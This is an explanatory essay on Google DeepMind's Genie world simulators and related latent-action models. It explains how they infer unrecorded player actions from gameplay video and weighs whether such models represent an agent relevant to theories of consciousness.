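# Latent Actions and the Absent Player: Does a World Simulator Trained on Gameplay Video Contain an Agent?

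## Genie and the player missing from its training data

Genie, an AI system that Google DeepMind published in 2024, turns a single picture, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, into something like a video game. Each time the user presses a button, the system generates the next frame. Genie learned the rules of these worlds from internet videos of people playing other games; no programmer wrote them. The videos showed the screen but did not record which buttons the players pressed, so during training the system had to infer a stand-in for the missing presses from the pictures. Researchers call this stand-in a latent action, "latent" because nobody observes it.

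If such a system learned to fill in the actions of people it never saw, does it contain some representation of an agent? The answer may matter beyond engineering, because several scientific theories of consciousness treat agency or a model of oneself as central.

### Simulators, video generators and game engines

A world simulator, usually called an "interactive world model" in the technical literature, is a trained model that generates the next video frame in response to a user's input. More generally, a world model predicts how an environment evolves and how actions affect it (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

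A video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3.1, takes a description and returns a finished clip. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test suite for interactive models, distinguishes those models from video generators by real-time control, which the generators lack. A video generator can generate the beginning and end of a clip together, whereas a simulator has to generate each frame without information about the user's next action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes frames already shown as history, and each new action as changing a future that the model has not yet generated.

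A game engine is also interactive, but programmers wrote its rules, such as how fast a character falls, what stops it, and what happens when it touches a coin. The engine keeps a record of where everything is and draws the picture from that record. A simulator like Genie has no hand-written rules, and its only record of the world is the frames it has already produced. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) describes the network in these models as handling both the dynamics and the visuals. Matrix-Game 4.0 itself is a hybrid, in which ordinary game code computes what happens and a network draws it. GameNGen, another simulator, runs the 1993 shooter *Doom* at 20 frames per second, though nobody programmed the rules of *Doom* into it.

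You can find out whether a conventional game contains a representation of its player by reading its code. Genie has no such code to read. Whatever it has learned about jumping, and whatever it may have learned about people who jump, is stored in several billion parameters.

### Thirty thousand hours of other people's games

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *Genie* from public internet videos of 2D platformers, side-view games in which a figure runs and jumps between ledges. They selected videos with suitable keywords in the title and a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough" in the title or description, then cut them into 55 million sixteen-second clips, about 244,000 hours in all. Much of this footage was poor, so team members rated 10,000 clips by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and kept the 6.8 million clips that passed, a little over 30,000 hours.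 A test model trained on this smaller set generated better video than one trained on the full collection.

One of the raters' criteria for a good clip was clear gameplay without distractions such as menu screens and streamers' faces. Many people who post gameplay put a small picture of themselves in the corner of the screen. The team had good reason to filter out such clips, since a face in the corner is noise to someone building a game generator, but doing so selected against the clips in which a player could be seen.

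Genie was designed to give users frame-by-frame control after training on video alone, without recorded controls. Bruce and colleagues contrasted it with two existing kinds of model. World models trained on video with recorded actions and let the user control every frame, while video models trained on video with text descriptions and let the user control the clip as a whole. Earlier researchers had tried to get frame-by-frame control from video alone in narrow settings, but not at scale or with worlds that a user could generate from a new picture. *Olaf-World* (2026) notes that most controllable video models still rely on keyboard and mouse logs collected from game engines, which tie a model to one particular set of controls. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the more general problem that videos show what happened, but often not what action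 caused it.

One part of Genie compares successive frames and assigns each change one of eight codes, called latent actions. Another part learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, the user chooses the code instead, by picking a number from 0 to 7. The numbers are unlabeled, so a new user cannot tell in advance what any of them does. But each does much the same thing from one picture to the next, so the paper compares learning them to "learning the buttons on a new controller". In the examples that Bruce and colleagues print, the codes behave as left, right, jump and do nothing.

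The Genie team also trained a separate, smaller model on videos of robot arms, ignoring the recordings of the robots' commands that existed for at least part of the footage. The codes again came to have consistent effects, such as moving the arm down, up or left, so the method does not depend on anything specific to games.

The 2024 Genie system was playable only in a limited sense. It generated about one frame per second and could take only the last sixteen frames into account, so sessions were slow and the scenery tended to change while it was out of view. People could still steer it, which is enough for the argument.

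### Player, character and agent

It is easy to run together two things that any gameplay video involves. The *player* is the person or program whose inputs produced the recording. The *character* is the figure on the screen that the player steers. When the character leaps a pit, the player has moved a thumb. The character appears in nearly every frame and the player in none, apart from the odd face in the corner. Genie plainly models characters, since it draws them and makes them move. Whether it models players is a harder matter, and only the second would be surprising. (The person who operates the finished simulator is neither of these, and "user" is the better word for that person.)

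An *action* is what someone or something does at a given moment out of the things it could have done, such as pressing left, pressing jump or pressing nothing. A *policy* is the rule for picking actions in the situations that come up. "Jump whenever there is a pit ahead" is a policy, and so is pressing buttons at random. For a small version of their experiment that other laboratories could repeat, Bruce and colleagues recorded a program that played this way in CoinRun, a platform game made for AI research. The program was a player in the sense that it picked actions by a policy, though it had no goal.

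In AI research, an agent is usually anything that acts on its surroundings according to some policy, which includes the random program. Philosophers, and most people in ordinary speech, also expect an agent to have goals, perhaps beliefs about how to reach them, and actions that make sense in light of both. Most of the people playing in Genie's training videos were agents in this fuller sense, trying to finish a level or to finish it quickly. A claim that Genie "represents an agent" could therefore mean that it represents a source of button presses or that it represents someone with goals. These are very different claims, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

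### From Genie to Genie 4

DeepMind has released three successors to Genie. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) announced in December 2024 a model that generates three-dimensional worlds, which a person or an AI system plays with keyboard and mouse. Most of its examples last ten to twenty seconds, and the longest lasts about a minute. It lists modelling other agents and predicting their behaviour among the abilities that emerged from training on a large quantity of video. But the agents in its illustrations of this ability are computer-controlled characters in the scene, not the player who was at the controls when the training footage was made.

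Genie 3 (August 2025) runs in real time at 24 frames per second, stays consistent for a few minutes, and lets the user change the weather or add a character by typing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, tested it with SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions inside game worlds, and observed that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. This observation concerns only the agent currently at the controls, whose instructions the simulator does not receive. It leaves open what the model may have learned about the people whose play it was trained on.

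In January 2026 Google made Genie 3 available to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States through a web application, Project Genie, with sessions capped at 60 seconds. Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, at first for a small group of testers. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it adds sound, spoken dialogue and more natural human movement. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that Ultra subscribers gained access on 18 November, and that Google kept Genie 3 available for longer sessions. Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. Mynavi News gives about one minute, The Indian Express up to two, and Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, "a few minutes".

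None of DeepMind's announcements of these later systems states where the actions in the training data came from. The one for Genie 2 mentions only a large video dataset. In a16z speedrun's interview *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder said the big challenge of the early work was where to get actions when using large collections of video without action labels. The announcements do not settle whether the later models infer actions from unlabelled video, though DeepMind staff may have said more about this elsewhere.

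The controls offer a weak hint about how Genie 2 was trained. Users had to discover what Genie's eight unnamed codes did, but in Genie 2 the W key means forward. DeepMind must therefore have linked keys to frames at some point, and it could have done so in at least three ways. It could have used footage with recorded keystrokes throughout. It could have used recorded keystrokes for a small part of the footage and trained a network on that part to label the rest, which is how VPT, an earlier system that Bruce and colleagues discuss, learned from internet video. Or it could have learned latent actions as before and then matched them to keys with a few labelled examples. Bruce and colleagues did something similar with Genie's codes in CoinRun, where as few as 200 labelled examples were enough. This step is not always easy, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still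 counts grounding latent actions in executable commands as an additional challenge. Genie 2 would have had to learn its own substitutes for players' actions only in the third case.

Genie 4 complicates the question further because it works with Google's Gemini models, which interpret the user's prompts and plan how events unfold. If someone found a model of an agent in the combined system, it would be hard to tell whether it came from training on gameplay video or from a language model trained on a vast amount of writing about people.

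For both reasons the argument has to rest on the 2024 system and on published models of the same type, which are numerous enough that it doesn't depend on a single system. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes two such models. LAPA learns a discrete set of latent actions from video, then maps them to robot movements using a small amount of labelled data. LDA-1B scales up the same idea on a mixture of data from different robots and other bodies. If DeepMind disclosed that Genie 4 learned from keystroke logs, the argument would no longer apply to Genie 4 but would still apply to the other models.

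### The argument

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has experiences, as a person does and a thermostat presumably does not. Scientific theories of consciousness are attempts to identify which processes make a system conscious. Some require agency, which means, roughly, that the system acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Others require a self-model, a representation of itself, as itself, that the system uses in its own processing. No theory is generally accepted, so researchers who assess AI systems often draw on several at once. They turn each theory's conditions into *indicator properties*, features that one can look for in a machine and whose presence counts as some evidence of consciousness. The strength of that evidence depends on how far one trusts the underlying theory, and no single indicator is conclusive.

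With that in place, the argument has four premises.

1. To learn a playable simulator from video alone, the system had to infer what the unseen players did.
2. A system that infers what players did represents an agent.
3. Some scientific theories of consciousness require agency or a self-model.
4. Representing an agent goes some way towards meeting that requirement.

If all four hold, a simulator like Genie partly meets a condition that some theories set for consciousness. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Genie is conscious, and Bruce and colleagues make neither claim. They presented Genie as a way to generate games and train other AI systems.

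Genie almost certainly had to infer something, since it had no button presses to work from, but it is less clear what it inferred. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* describes the target of such models as the change that was "implicitly enacted", and a change on the screen can come from the player, an enemy or a drifting cloud.

The argument depends more on the step from inferring actions to representing an agent. A person or program makes every button press, so a system that could separate what the player caused from what the game would have done anyway would have distinguished the player from the rest of the game, which looks like the beginning of a representation of the player. But a tracker can work out the direction of each step from footprints that contain no account of the walker. Eight codes might likewise label every press correctly without representing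 who was pressing or why. After training, Bruce and colleagues also discard the component that infers the actions, so it is absent when somebody plays. They keep only the list of eight codes, and the user's choices replace the inferred actions.

The third premise only describes certain theories, so one can accept it without believing them. But it makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because these theories require the system itself to be an agent or to have a model of itself, and the players in the videos are other people. A defender of the argument would have to show that modelling another's agency uses some of the same machinery as being an agent or modelling oneself, and that a simulator trained on platform games has that machinery and uses it when it runs.

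## How Genie learns actions from video alone

If the simulator retains any trace of the players, that trace comes from how Genie fills in their missing button presses. Genie does this with its latent action model, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. They are trained together solely to reconstruct the next frame of a video.

### Encoder, code and decoder

Take a recorded clip and stop it at some frame. For that moment the exercise runs as follows.

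1. The encoder takes in all the frames so far and also the next one. It outputs 32 numbers that describe the change from the current frame to the next.
2. The system compares these numbers with eight stored sets of 32 numbers, called the codebook, and swaps them for the closest set. That set is the latent action.
3. The decoder takes in the frames so far and the latent actions, but not the next frame. It outputs a guess at the next frame.
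4. The training procedure measures how far the guess is from the real next frame and adjusts both networks to shrink the gap.

Training works somewhat like a game between two people looking at the clip. One has seen the next frame and can send the other only one word from a list of eight. The other then has to draw the frame. The words mean nothing at first, but they acquire meanings over many rounds because the drawings come out better when the pair use them consistently.

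Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, trained a close relative of this model and wrote out the quantity that training reduces:

‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖²

This formula is the reconstruction loss, which adds up the squared pixel differences between the real next frame, xₜ₊₁, and the decoder's prediction, x̂ₜ₊₁. No term in it refers to a player or a button. Schmidt and Jiang call the encoder an inverse dynamics model, because it works back from an effect to its cause, and the decoder a forward dynamics model.

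### Vector quantisation

The swap in step 2 is called vector quantisation. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the version that Genie's training objective builds on. If ã is the encoder's output and e₁ to e₈ are the codebook entries, the system picks the entry eₖ that minimises the distance ‖ã − eₖ‖.

This raises a technical difficulty. Neural networks learn from gradients, which tell the training procedure in which direction to nudge each number so that the loss falls. A nearest-match look-up provides no useful gradient, because a tiny nudge to the encoder's output almost never changes which entry is closest. Van den Oord and colleagues got round this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if the swap had not happened. But the copied gradient skips the codebook, so the entries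 themselves would never improve. They therefore added two terms to the loss. Applied to next-frame prediction, with e as the chosen entry, the whole thing reads:

L = ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖² + ‖sg[ã] − e‖² + β‖ã − sg[e]‖²

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats whatever is in the brackets as fixed. The reconstruction term trains the encoder and the decoder. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output from drifting away from the entry. The weight β was 0.25 in the 2017 experiments, and results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.0. Bruce and colleagues say they based their objective on this one but don't write out their own version, so Genie's exact loss may differ in detail.

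*Generative Models* (2026) explains that under the codebook loss, each entry should end up at the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Training thus sorts millions of frame-to-frame changes into eight groups and puts one entry at the centre of each.

### What the bottleneck leaves in the code

A bottleneck limits how much information the latent action can carry. Without it, as Schmidt and Jiang point out, the encoder could copy the whole next frame into the latent action and the decoder could copy it out again, predicting the frame perfectly without learning anything about actions. Since the decoder already has the earlier frames, the encoder gains nothing by transmitting what they make predictable, such as a brick wall that was already there or the next few pixels of a fall. It does best to use its one code for whatever the earlier frames don't determine.

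In a game, much of what past frames can't predict depends on the player. The same character on the same ledge may jump or stand still. Schmidt and Jiang hypothesize that the player's true action is a highly efficient summary of the difference between two frames, "at least in deterministic environments", where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The qualification matters because an enemy that moves at random is as hard to predict from past frames as the player is.

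Suppose that at each step a character is equally likely to move one unit left (−1), stay put (0) or move one unit right (+1), and that the decoder has to predict the move.

With no code, the decoder has to make the same guess every time. The best guess is the average, 0, which is wrong by 1 in two cases out of three, so the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. As Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018) describe in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, a model that makes a single prediction learns the mean of all the possible outcomes. On a screen, the mean would show the character faintly in three places at once.

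With two codes, one can stand for "right" and the other for "left or still". The decoder predicts +1 for "right", which is exact, and −1/2 for the other code, which is off by 1/2 for both "left" and "still". The mean squared error is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. Grouping "still" with "right" works equally well, so training finds one solution or the other by chance. Grouping "left" with "right" would leave the error at 2/3, the same as with no code.

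With three codes, each move has its own code and the error is 0. A fourth code would not reduce the error in this toy world, but in a real game it would represent some other unpredictable change, whether or not the player caused it.

The code in this example doesn't need to include the character's position, because the decoder can get that from the earlier frames. Genie's training frames are 160 pixels wide, so specifying the position would take a choice among 160 values, while specifying the move takes a choice among only three. How much the code reduces the decoder's error depends on how unpredictable the move is. Suppose the character has a 90% chance of moving right, counted as 1, and a 10% chance of staying put, counted as 0. The decoder could predict 0.9 without any code and have a mean squared error of only 0.09. If the earlier frames completely determine the move, a code for it doesn't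 reduce the error at all, even though the player still pressed a button. A latent action therefore labels the part of the next frame that the earlier frames don't predict, and it matches the player's input only to the extent that the player caused that unpredicted change.

Each label is one of eight codes, so it can hold at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no choices. Genie's videos run at 10 frames a second, so the labels carry at most 30 bits a second, and less if some codes occur more often than others. By comparison, a single uncompressed frame of 160 by 90 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes 345,600 bits. A controller with eight independent buttons allows 256 combinations at any moment, or 8 bits, so Genie has too few codes to give each combination its own, even if the codes represented only button presses.

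Three bits can still convey a lot when the decoder is good. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole images from a 3D game environment into 27 bits each and then reconstructed them. The reconstructions largely kept the room layout and nearby walls, but the network generated new textures.

We can infer little about how many actions the players had from the codebook's size of eight. Bruce and colleagues found that a larger codebook improved the model but made it harder for people and AI agents to play, and they kept the codebook small so that a person could learn the controls. They used six codes for the small CoinRun version.

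### The dynamics model

The decoder exists only to train the codes. The frames a user sees come from the dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the whole latent action model.

Bruce and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first trained a video tokenizer, which compresses each frame into several hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Then they trained the latent action model on raw pixels and, alongside it, the dynamics model on tokens. The dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the past frames and the latent actions inferred for them. During training, they hid a random share of its input tokens, at least half on average, and penalised it for giving low probability to the correct tokens of the next frame. To generate a frame, the model fills in the tokens over 25 passes.

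The latent actions reach the dynamics model through a stop-gradient, as in the loss above, so the dynamics model's errors update the dynamics model but not the encoder. The codes therefore get their meanings entirely from the small decoder's reconstructions, and the dynamics model has to learn what each code does. Bruce and colleagues report that learning the codes with the small decoder worked better than learning them through the dynamics model. They also found that the codes steered the video better when the model added them to its internal representation of the frames than when it appended them to it, which is the more common practice.

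### What is left when somebody plays

After training, Bruce and colleagues throw away the latent action model's encoder and decoder and keep only its codebook, which has eight entries of 32 numbers each, or 256 numbers in total.

When a user picks a number, the system looks up the matching codebook entry and passes it to the dynamics model together with the tokens of the starting picture. The dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame, the tokenizer turns them back into an image, and the user picks again.

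The encoder couldn't work during play even if it were present, because it needs the next frame, which doesn't exist until the user has chosen an action. The user's choice replaces the action that the encoder inferred during training. The encoder's absence is a problem for the simplest version of the previous section's argument, because the remaining component, the dynamics model, always received the action codes as input and was never trained to infer them. If the playable Genie represents players at all, the representation has to be in the dynamics model's parameters.

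Researchers can bring the encoder back for other purposes. Bruce and colleagues note that the system can re-create a training clip from its opening frame and the codes the encoder inferred from the rest of the clip, and they used the encoder to label videos in the CoinRun imitation test. In both cases the encoder works on an existing recording.

### How well the codes steer the video

To measure control, Bruce and colleagues compared two versions of the same clip. For one, the dynamics model received the codes that the encoder had inferred from the real video, and for the other it received codes picked at random. They scored each version by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a standard measure of how closely one image matches another, on which higher is closer. The difference is their measure of controllability:

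ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the real frame at step t, x̂ₜ is the frame generated from the inferred codes, and x̂′ₜ is the frame generated from the random ones. They measured this at the fourth step. A score of zero would mean the choice of codes made no difference to how closely the video followed the original.

They used it to decide whether the latent action model should work from raw pixels or from the tokenizer's output. The table also gives the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a measure of video quality that tends to match human judgement.

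| Training video | Input to the latent action model | ΔPSNR (higher means more control) | FVD (lower means better video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Pixels | 1.91 | 40.1 |
| Platform games | Tokens | 1.33 | 38.8 |
| Robot arms | Pixels | 2.07 | 136.4 |
| Robot arms | Tokens | 1.65 | 257.8 |

PSNR is logarithmic, so a gap of 1.91 means that random codes left roughly 55% more squared error than inferred ones. Inferring actions from pixels gave more control than inferring them from tokens in both settings, and Bruce and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer loses some information about movement. The token version still produced slightly better video on platform games, so better video doesn't always come with more control.

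These figures come from models of 1 to 2.5 billion parameters, smaller than the final Genie. They show that the codes carry information about what happened next, but not necessarily about the player, since a code that tracked a scrolling background would also raise the score.

The evidence that each code keeps its meaning from scene to scene is mostly visual. In the examples Bruce and colleagues print, the codes for left, right, jump and do nothing, each applied five times in a row, had the same effect from four different starting frames. The robot-arm examples use three starting frames. These are selected examples with no count of failures, but the CoinRun test supports them, because a fixed table from codes to buttons that ignored what was on the screen was good enough to play with.

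The consistency is surprising because the loss does not require it. The decoder has access to the scene, so code 3 could mean "left" in a forest and "jump" in a cave without making the reconstruction worse, as long as the encoder followed the same convention. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that latent actions need not mean the same thing everywhere, but they expected neural networks to learn shared meanings because the same action tends to have similar effects in different situations. Schmidt and Jiang attribute the consistency partly to vector quantisation, arguing that a short list of codes forces the encoder to reuse them across scenes.

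Learning the effects of actions the players never took is a further difficulty. In training, each moment of video comes with one code for what happened next, but a user can choose any of the eight. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* describes the general problem, which is a standard result in causal inference. A model that only predicts what it observes may learn which events occur together without learning what would have happened under a different action. Variety in the videos gives Genie some help, because other players in similar situations acted differently. Genie also works on images far from its training data. When it was given an image made by a text-to-image model, a single latent action moved the foreground further than the background, as a real change of viewpoint would. Three bits are too few to specify how far each layer of a scene should shift,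 so the dynamics model must have supplied that information.

### Where the method came from

Genie's method for learning actions grew out of several years of smaller experiments, which differed mainly in how they limited the information the latent action code could hold.

Rybkin, Pertsch and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what you can do before doing anything*, used a code that varies continuously. Their loss rewards accurate prediction of the next frame and adds a penalty that grows with the amount of information the code contains about the frames. They also required that codes for successive steps combine into one code for the whole movement, which pushes details of the scenery out of the codes. They tested the method on a simulated arm with one joint and on footage of a robot pushing objects, and needed only a few labelled examples to match the codes to real commands. They stated their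 assumption that in a video of an agent acting, the agent is the main source of change.

Edwards and colleagues used a short list of separate codes and no encoder. Their network predicted an outcome for every code, and training corrected only the prediction closest to what actually happened, because correcting all of them would have pulled each one toward the average outcome. They compared the approach to watching a friend play a video game and then picking up the joystick. Ashley Edwards later became a leader of the Genie project.

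In *Playable Video Generation*, Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues (2021) built a system that lets a user pick one of a few learned actions at every step and generates video in response. They worked with tennis footage, robot video and a video game, and assumed that each clip shows a single agent. Because a tennis player's movements vary slightly each time, they paired each action during training with a continuous quantity for how it was performed. They also added a term to the loss that rewards the use of all the actions, since the system could otherwise use only one.

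Schmidt and Jiang combined an encoder, vector quantisation and next-frame prediction in essentially the same way as Genie, and tested the system on the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun. They wanted AI agents to learn to play from unlabelled video, and they saw the small sets of codes in earlier systems as a limitation. Bruce and colleagues needed a simulator that a human could operate, so they went back to a small set. They also dropped many of the assumptions built into Menapace and colleagues' system so that Genie could work at scale and from new pictures.

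Genie's training objective does not assume that there is a single agent or that an agent causes most of the change, but platform games come close to meeting both conditions. The method has since spread through robotics, and *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of three main ways to learn control from video. The paper warns that the method's codes may mix changes the agent can control with exogenous ones, which happen regardless of what the agent does.

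VPT, a system that learned to play *Minecraft* from internet video, differed from Genie in starting with real button presses. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how the developers paid contractors to record their play, then used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the surrounding video. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that reviews the system, about 2,000 hours of labelled play were enough to label 70,000 hours of video. VPT's labelling model could use frames from before the action and well after it, whereas Genie's encoder sees only one frame after it.

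VPT's inverse model learns from labeled actions, so a researcher can count its errors, such as outputting "jump" where a contractor walked forward. But games with other controls require new recordings of players' actions, and Genie's training videos came from hundreds of different games. Genie's encoder learns without such recordings, so there are no correct labels to check its codes against. If it gives the same code to a jump and a lurch of the camera, training penalizes this only when the predicted next frame is worse.

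## What a latent action stands for: a button press, a movement or any visible change

Genie's encoder never received button presses, so the codes called "latent actions" may not represent actions. A code could stand for the player's *command* (the button being held) or the character's *movement*, whatever caused it. It could also stand for any *unpredicted change* on the screen, meaning one the earlier frames gave no sign of, whether or not the character was involved.

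When a player presses right on open ground and the character steps right, all three readings fit, so only other kinds of examples can distinguish them.

| What happens | Command | Movement | Unpredicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player presses right on open ground | Right | Right | A step to the right |
| The player presses right against a wall | Right | None | None |
| A sudden gust pushes an idle character | None | Right | A step to the right |
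| A steady wind keeps pushing the idle character | None | Right | None |
| The camera pans across a still scene without warning | None | None | The whole picture shifts |
| An enemy turns round at random | None | None | The enemy's turn |

When a character is against a wall, the next frame is the same whether the player is pressing the button to move toward it or has put the controller down. The encoder might infer the press from earlier frames, since a player who has just run up to a wall is probably still holding the button. But the decoder has those frames too, so a code for the press would not improve its prediction. Conversely, a gust of wind can move the character when the player presses nothing. If it produces the same pair of frames as a press of the right button, the encoder gives both the same code, and anyone who reads that code as a command will wrongly attribute the movement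 to the player.

The reconstruction loss rewards a latent action code only for capturing visible change, so how well the code matches the button press or the movement depends on the footage.

### Commands that leave no trace

Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, compared commands with visible changes in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game for which they had both video and recorded inputs. From about 34,000 pairs of successive frames, they picked out those in which almost nothing on the screen changed. In about 78% of these, the player had issued no command. In the other 22%, the player had issued a command that had no effect, usually a step towards an obstacle and less often a failed attempt to craft or place an object. The picture also sometimes changed when the player did nothing, for example because the status display updated.

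The 22% is a share of the still moments, not of all commands, so it doesn't measure how often a press fails. It does mean that even a researcher with the recorded inputs can't simply check the codes against them. When a player presses toward a wall and doesn't move, a code for "nothing happened" describes the picture correctly but doesn't match the command. Ayalew and colleagues accordingly attribute some of the overlap between commands in their model's codes to real ambiguity in the data.

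### Why the largest unpredicted change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out the consequences of the reconstruction loss by replacing the neural networks with matrices, which makes the problem solvable on paper. In their model, the next frame is the current frame plus two changes:

o′ = o + q + ε

Here o and o′ are the current and next frames, written as lists of numbers. The change that the player causes is q, and ε is exogenous change, which the player does not cause. A matrix X maps the player's action a to its effect, so q = Xa. The encoder computes a code z = Co + Do′, and the decoder predicts the next frame as Ao + Bz. The bottleneck is that the code is a much shorter list than the frame. Training adjusts A, B, C and D to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

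If neither kind of change is correlated with the current frame, the loss simplifies to

L = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

where E is the average over the data and I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. D compresses the total change into the code, B expands it again, and the loss measures what the round trip destroys. Minimising it amounts to principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most and discards the rest. Only the sum q + ε appears in the formula, so nothing in training separates the player's contribution from everyone else's.

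PCA assigns each direction a variance, λ₁ for the largest, λ₂ for the next and so on. A code of d numbers keeps the d largest, and the lowest achievable loss is the sum of those it drops:

L* = λ_{d+1} + λ_{d+2} + …

When there is no exogenous change, all variation comes from the player. A code with at least as many numbers as the action then brings the loss to zero and contains the whole action, even though training used no labels. This result is the best theoretical support for the method. The code may contain a mixture of the action's components instead of the original components, since any invertible mixture does equally well. A shorter code keeps only the part of the action with the most visible effect.

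The result still holds under noise that is independent and equally strong in every direction, such as grain from a camera sensor. Such noise raises every λ by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged, so the reconstructions get worse but what the code stands for does not change. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, noise with half the standard deviation of the player's signal made a negligible difference.

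Other agents are different, because their actions change particular parts of the picture in a structured way. The code then stores whatever varies most, no matter who caused it.

Suppose the change on the screen has two independent parts: the player's, p, with variance 1, and a bystander's, b, with variance 4. The code is a single number, which can mix the two in any proportion:

z = p cos θ + b sin θ

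At θ = 0° the code records only the player, and at 90° only the bystander. The variance it preserves is cos²θ + 4 sin²θ, or 1 + 3 sin²θ. The total variance is 5, so the loss is

L(θ) = 4 − 3 sin²θ

A code that describes only the player leaves a loss of 4, an even mixture of player and bystander leaves 2.5, and a code that describes only the bystander leaves 1. Training therefore moves the code steadily towards the bystander until it contains nothing about the player. The decoder then draws the bystander correctly and puts the player's character in its average position.

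Zhang and colleagues analysed codes made of continuous numbers and left vector quantisation for later work, but a similar example works with a short list of codes. Suppose the player moves one unit left or right and the bystander moves two, with each direction equally likely, so the variances are again 1 and 4. With two codes, the loss is lowest when they label the bystander's direction. With four codes the loss falls to zero, but each code stands for a combination such as "player left, bystander right", so no single code means "left".

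A longer code of continuous numbers doesn't keep other agents' actions out either. Zhang and colleagues simulated a player whose actions had eight numbers and other agents whose actions also had eight. When the change caused by the other agents had a variance of 0.25 and the player's had a variance of 1, the code captured the player's actions first, and the best code length was eight. When the other agents' variance was 4, no length worked, because any code long enough to capture the player's actions also captured theirs.

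"Varies most" is measured by the loss, which adds up squared pixel errors, so a large, bright cloud can outweigh a small, grey character. Only variation that the decoder can't predict counts, so an enemy that paces back and forth at a constant speed takes up little of the code. For the same reason, a player with predictable habits drops out of the code. The next section discusses this complication.

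Zhang and colleagues fixed the simulated failure by adding a second term to the loss, which penalised the model when a linear function of the code failed to give the true action. They applied it only to examples with a recorded action, and labels on 1% of the data were enough for the model to learn the player's actions despite the other agents. Their proof covers a more artificial case, in which the added term outweighs everything else and the player's effects are cleanly separate from the exogenous ones. The fix works because the added term ties the code to the player's actions, and Genie's loss had no such term.

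### Distractors in trained networks

Real networks are not linear, so they might find the player where linear models can't. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using four tasks in which a simulated body, such as a cheetah or a humanoid, has to run, hop or walk. They recorded 5,000 runs of each task in two versions, one clean and one with distractors (videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour). They then trained Schmidt and Jiang's model, a close relative of Genie, and judged its codes in two ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple separate predictor, to recover the true action from the code. Second, they trained an agent to act from the codes, with a small number of labelled runs to translate them into real commands.

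With distractors in the video, the codes were poor and the agent did worse than simpler methods with the same labels. Removing vector quantisation greatly improved the codes on clean video, perhaps because these tasks use continuous actions, but made almost no difference on distracting video. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that a tight bottleneck can make the codes worse, because background noise may explain the change in the picture more easily than the action does, and the encoder cannot tell the two apart.

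Their redesigned model improved the probe's results eightfold, partly by widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. They reason that an encoder that can't separate action from noise should record everything, so that the true action is somewhere in the code. Genie instead uses a narrow code, which records the player cleanly only if the player's actions are the most compact explanation of what changes. If something else explains the changes more compactly, narrowing the code removes the player's actions, as in the example with the bystander.

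Even the redesigned model gave an agent only slightly better than one that simply copied the labelled runs. When Nikulin and colleagues used those labels while training the latent action model itself, labels for 2.5% of the data raised the agent's performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what an agent achieved with every action labelled. Labels for 1% of the data fixed more of the problem in the linear simulation, though the two studies measured success differently.

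Nikulin and colleagues point out that earlier successes came from footage in which the agent's actions explain most of the change, such as video of a robot arm in front of a static background. Their experiments don't refute those successes, but they show how much the successes depended on the choice of video.

### Copying the next frame into the code

A latent action can also fail by encoding what the next frame will look like. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. If the background changes unpredictably, only the next frame shows the new background. The encoder receives that frame but the decoder does not, so the decoder can get information about the change only through the latent action. The paper proves for linear models that, if exogenous change can affect the picture in every direction, no latent action that minimises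 the loss is independent of the next frame's background. How strong the effect is depends on how often the background changes and how much each change alters the frame.

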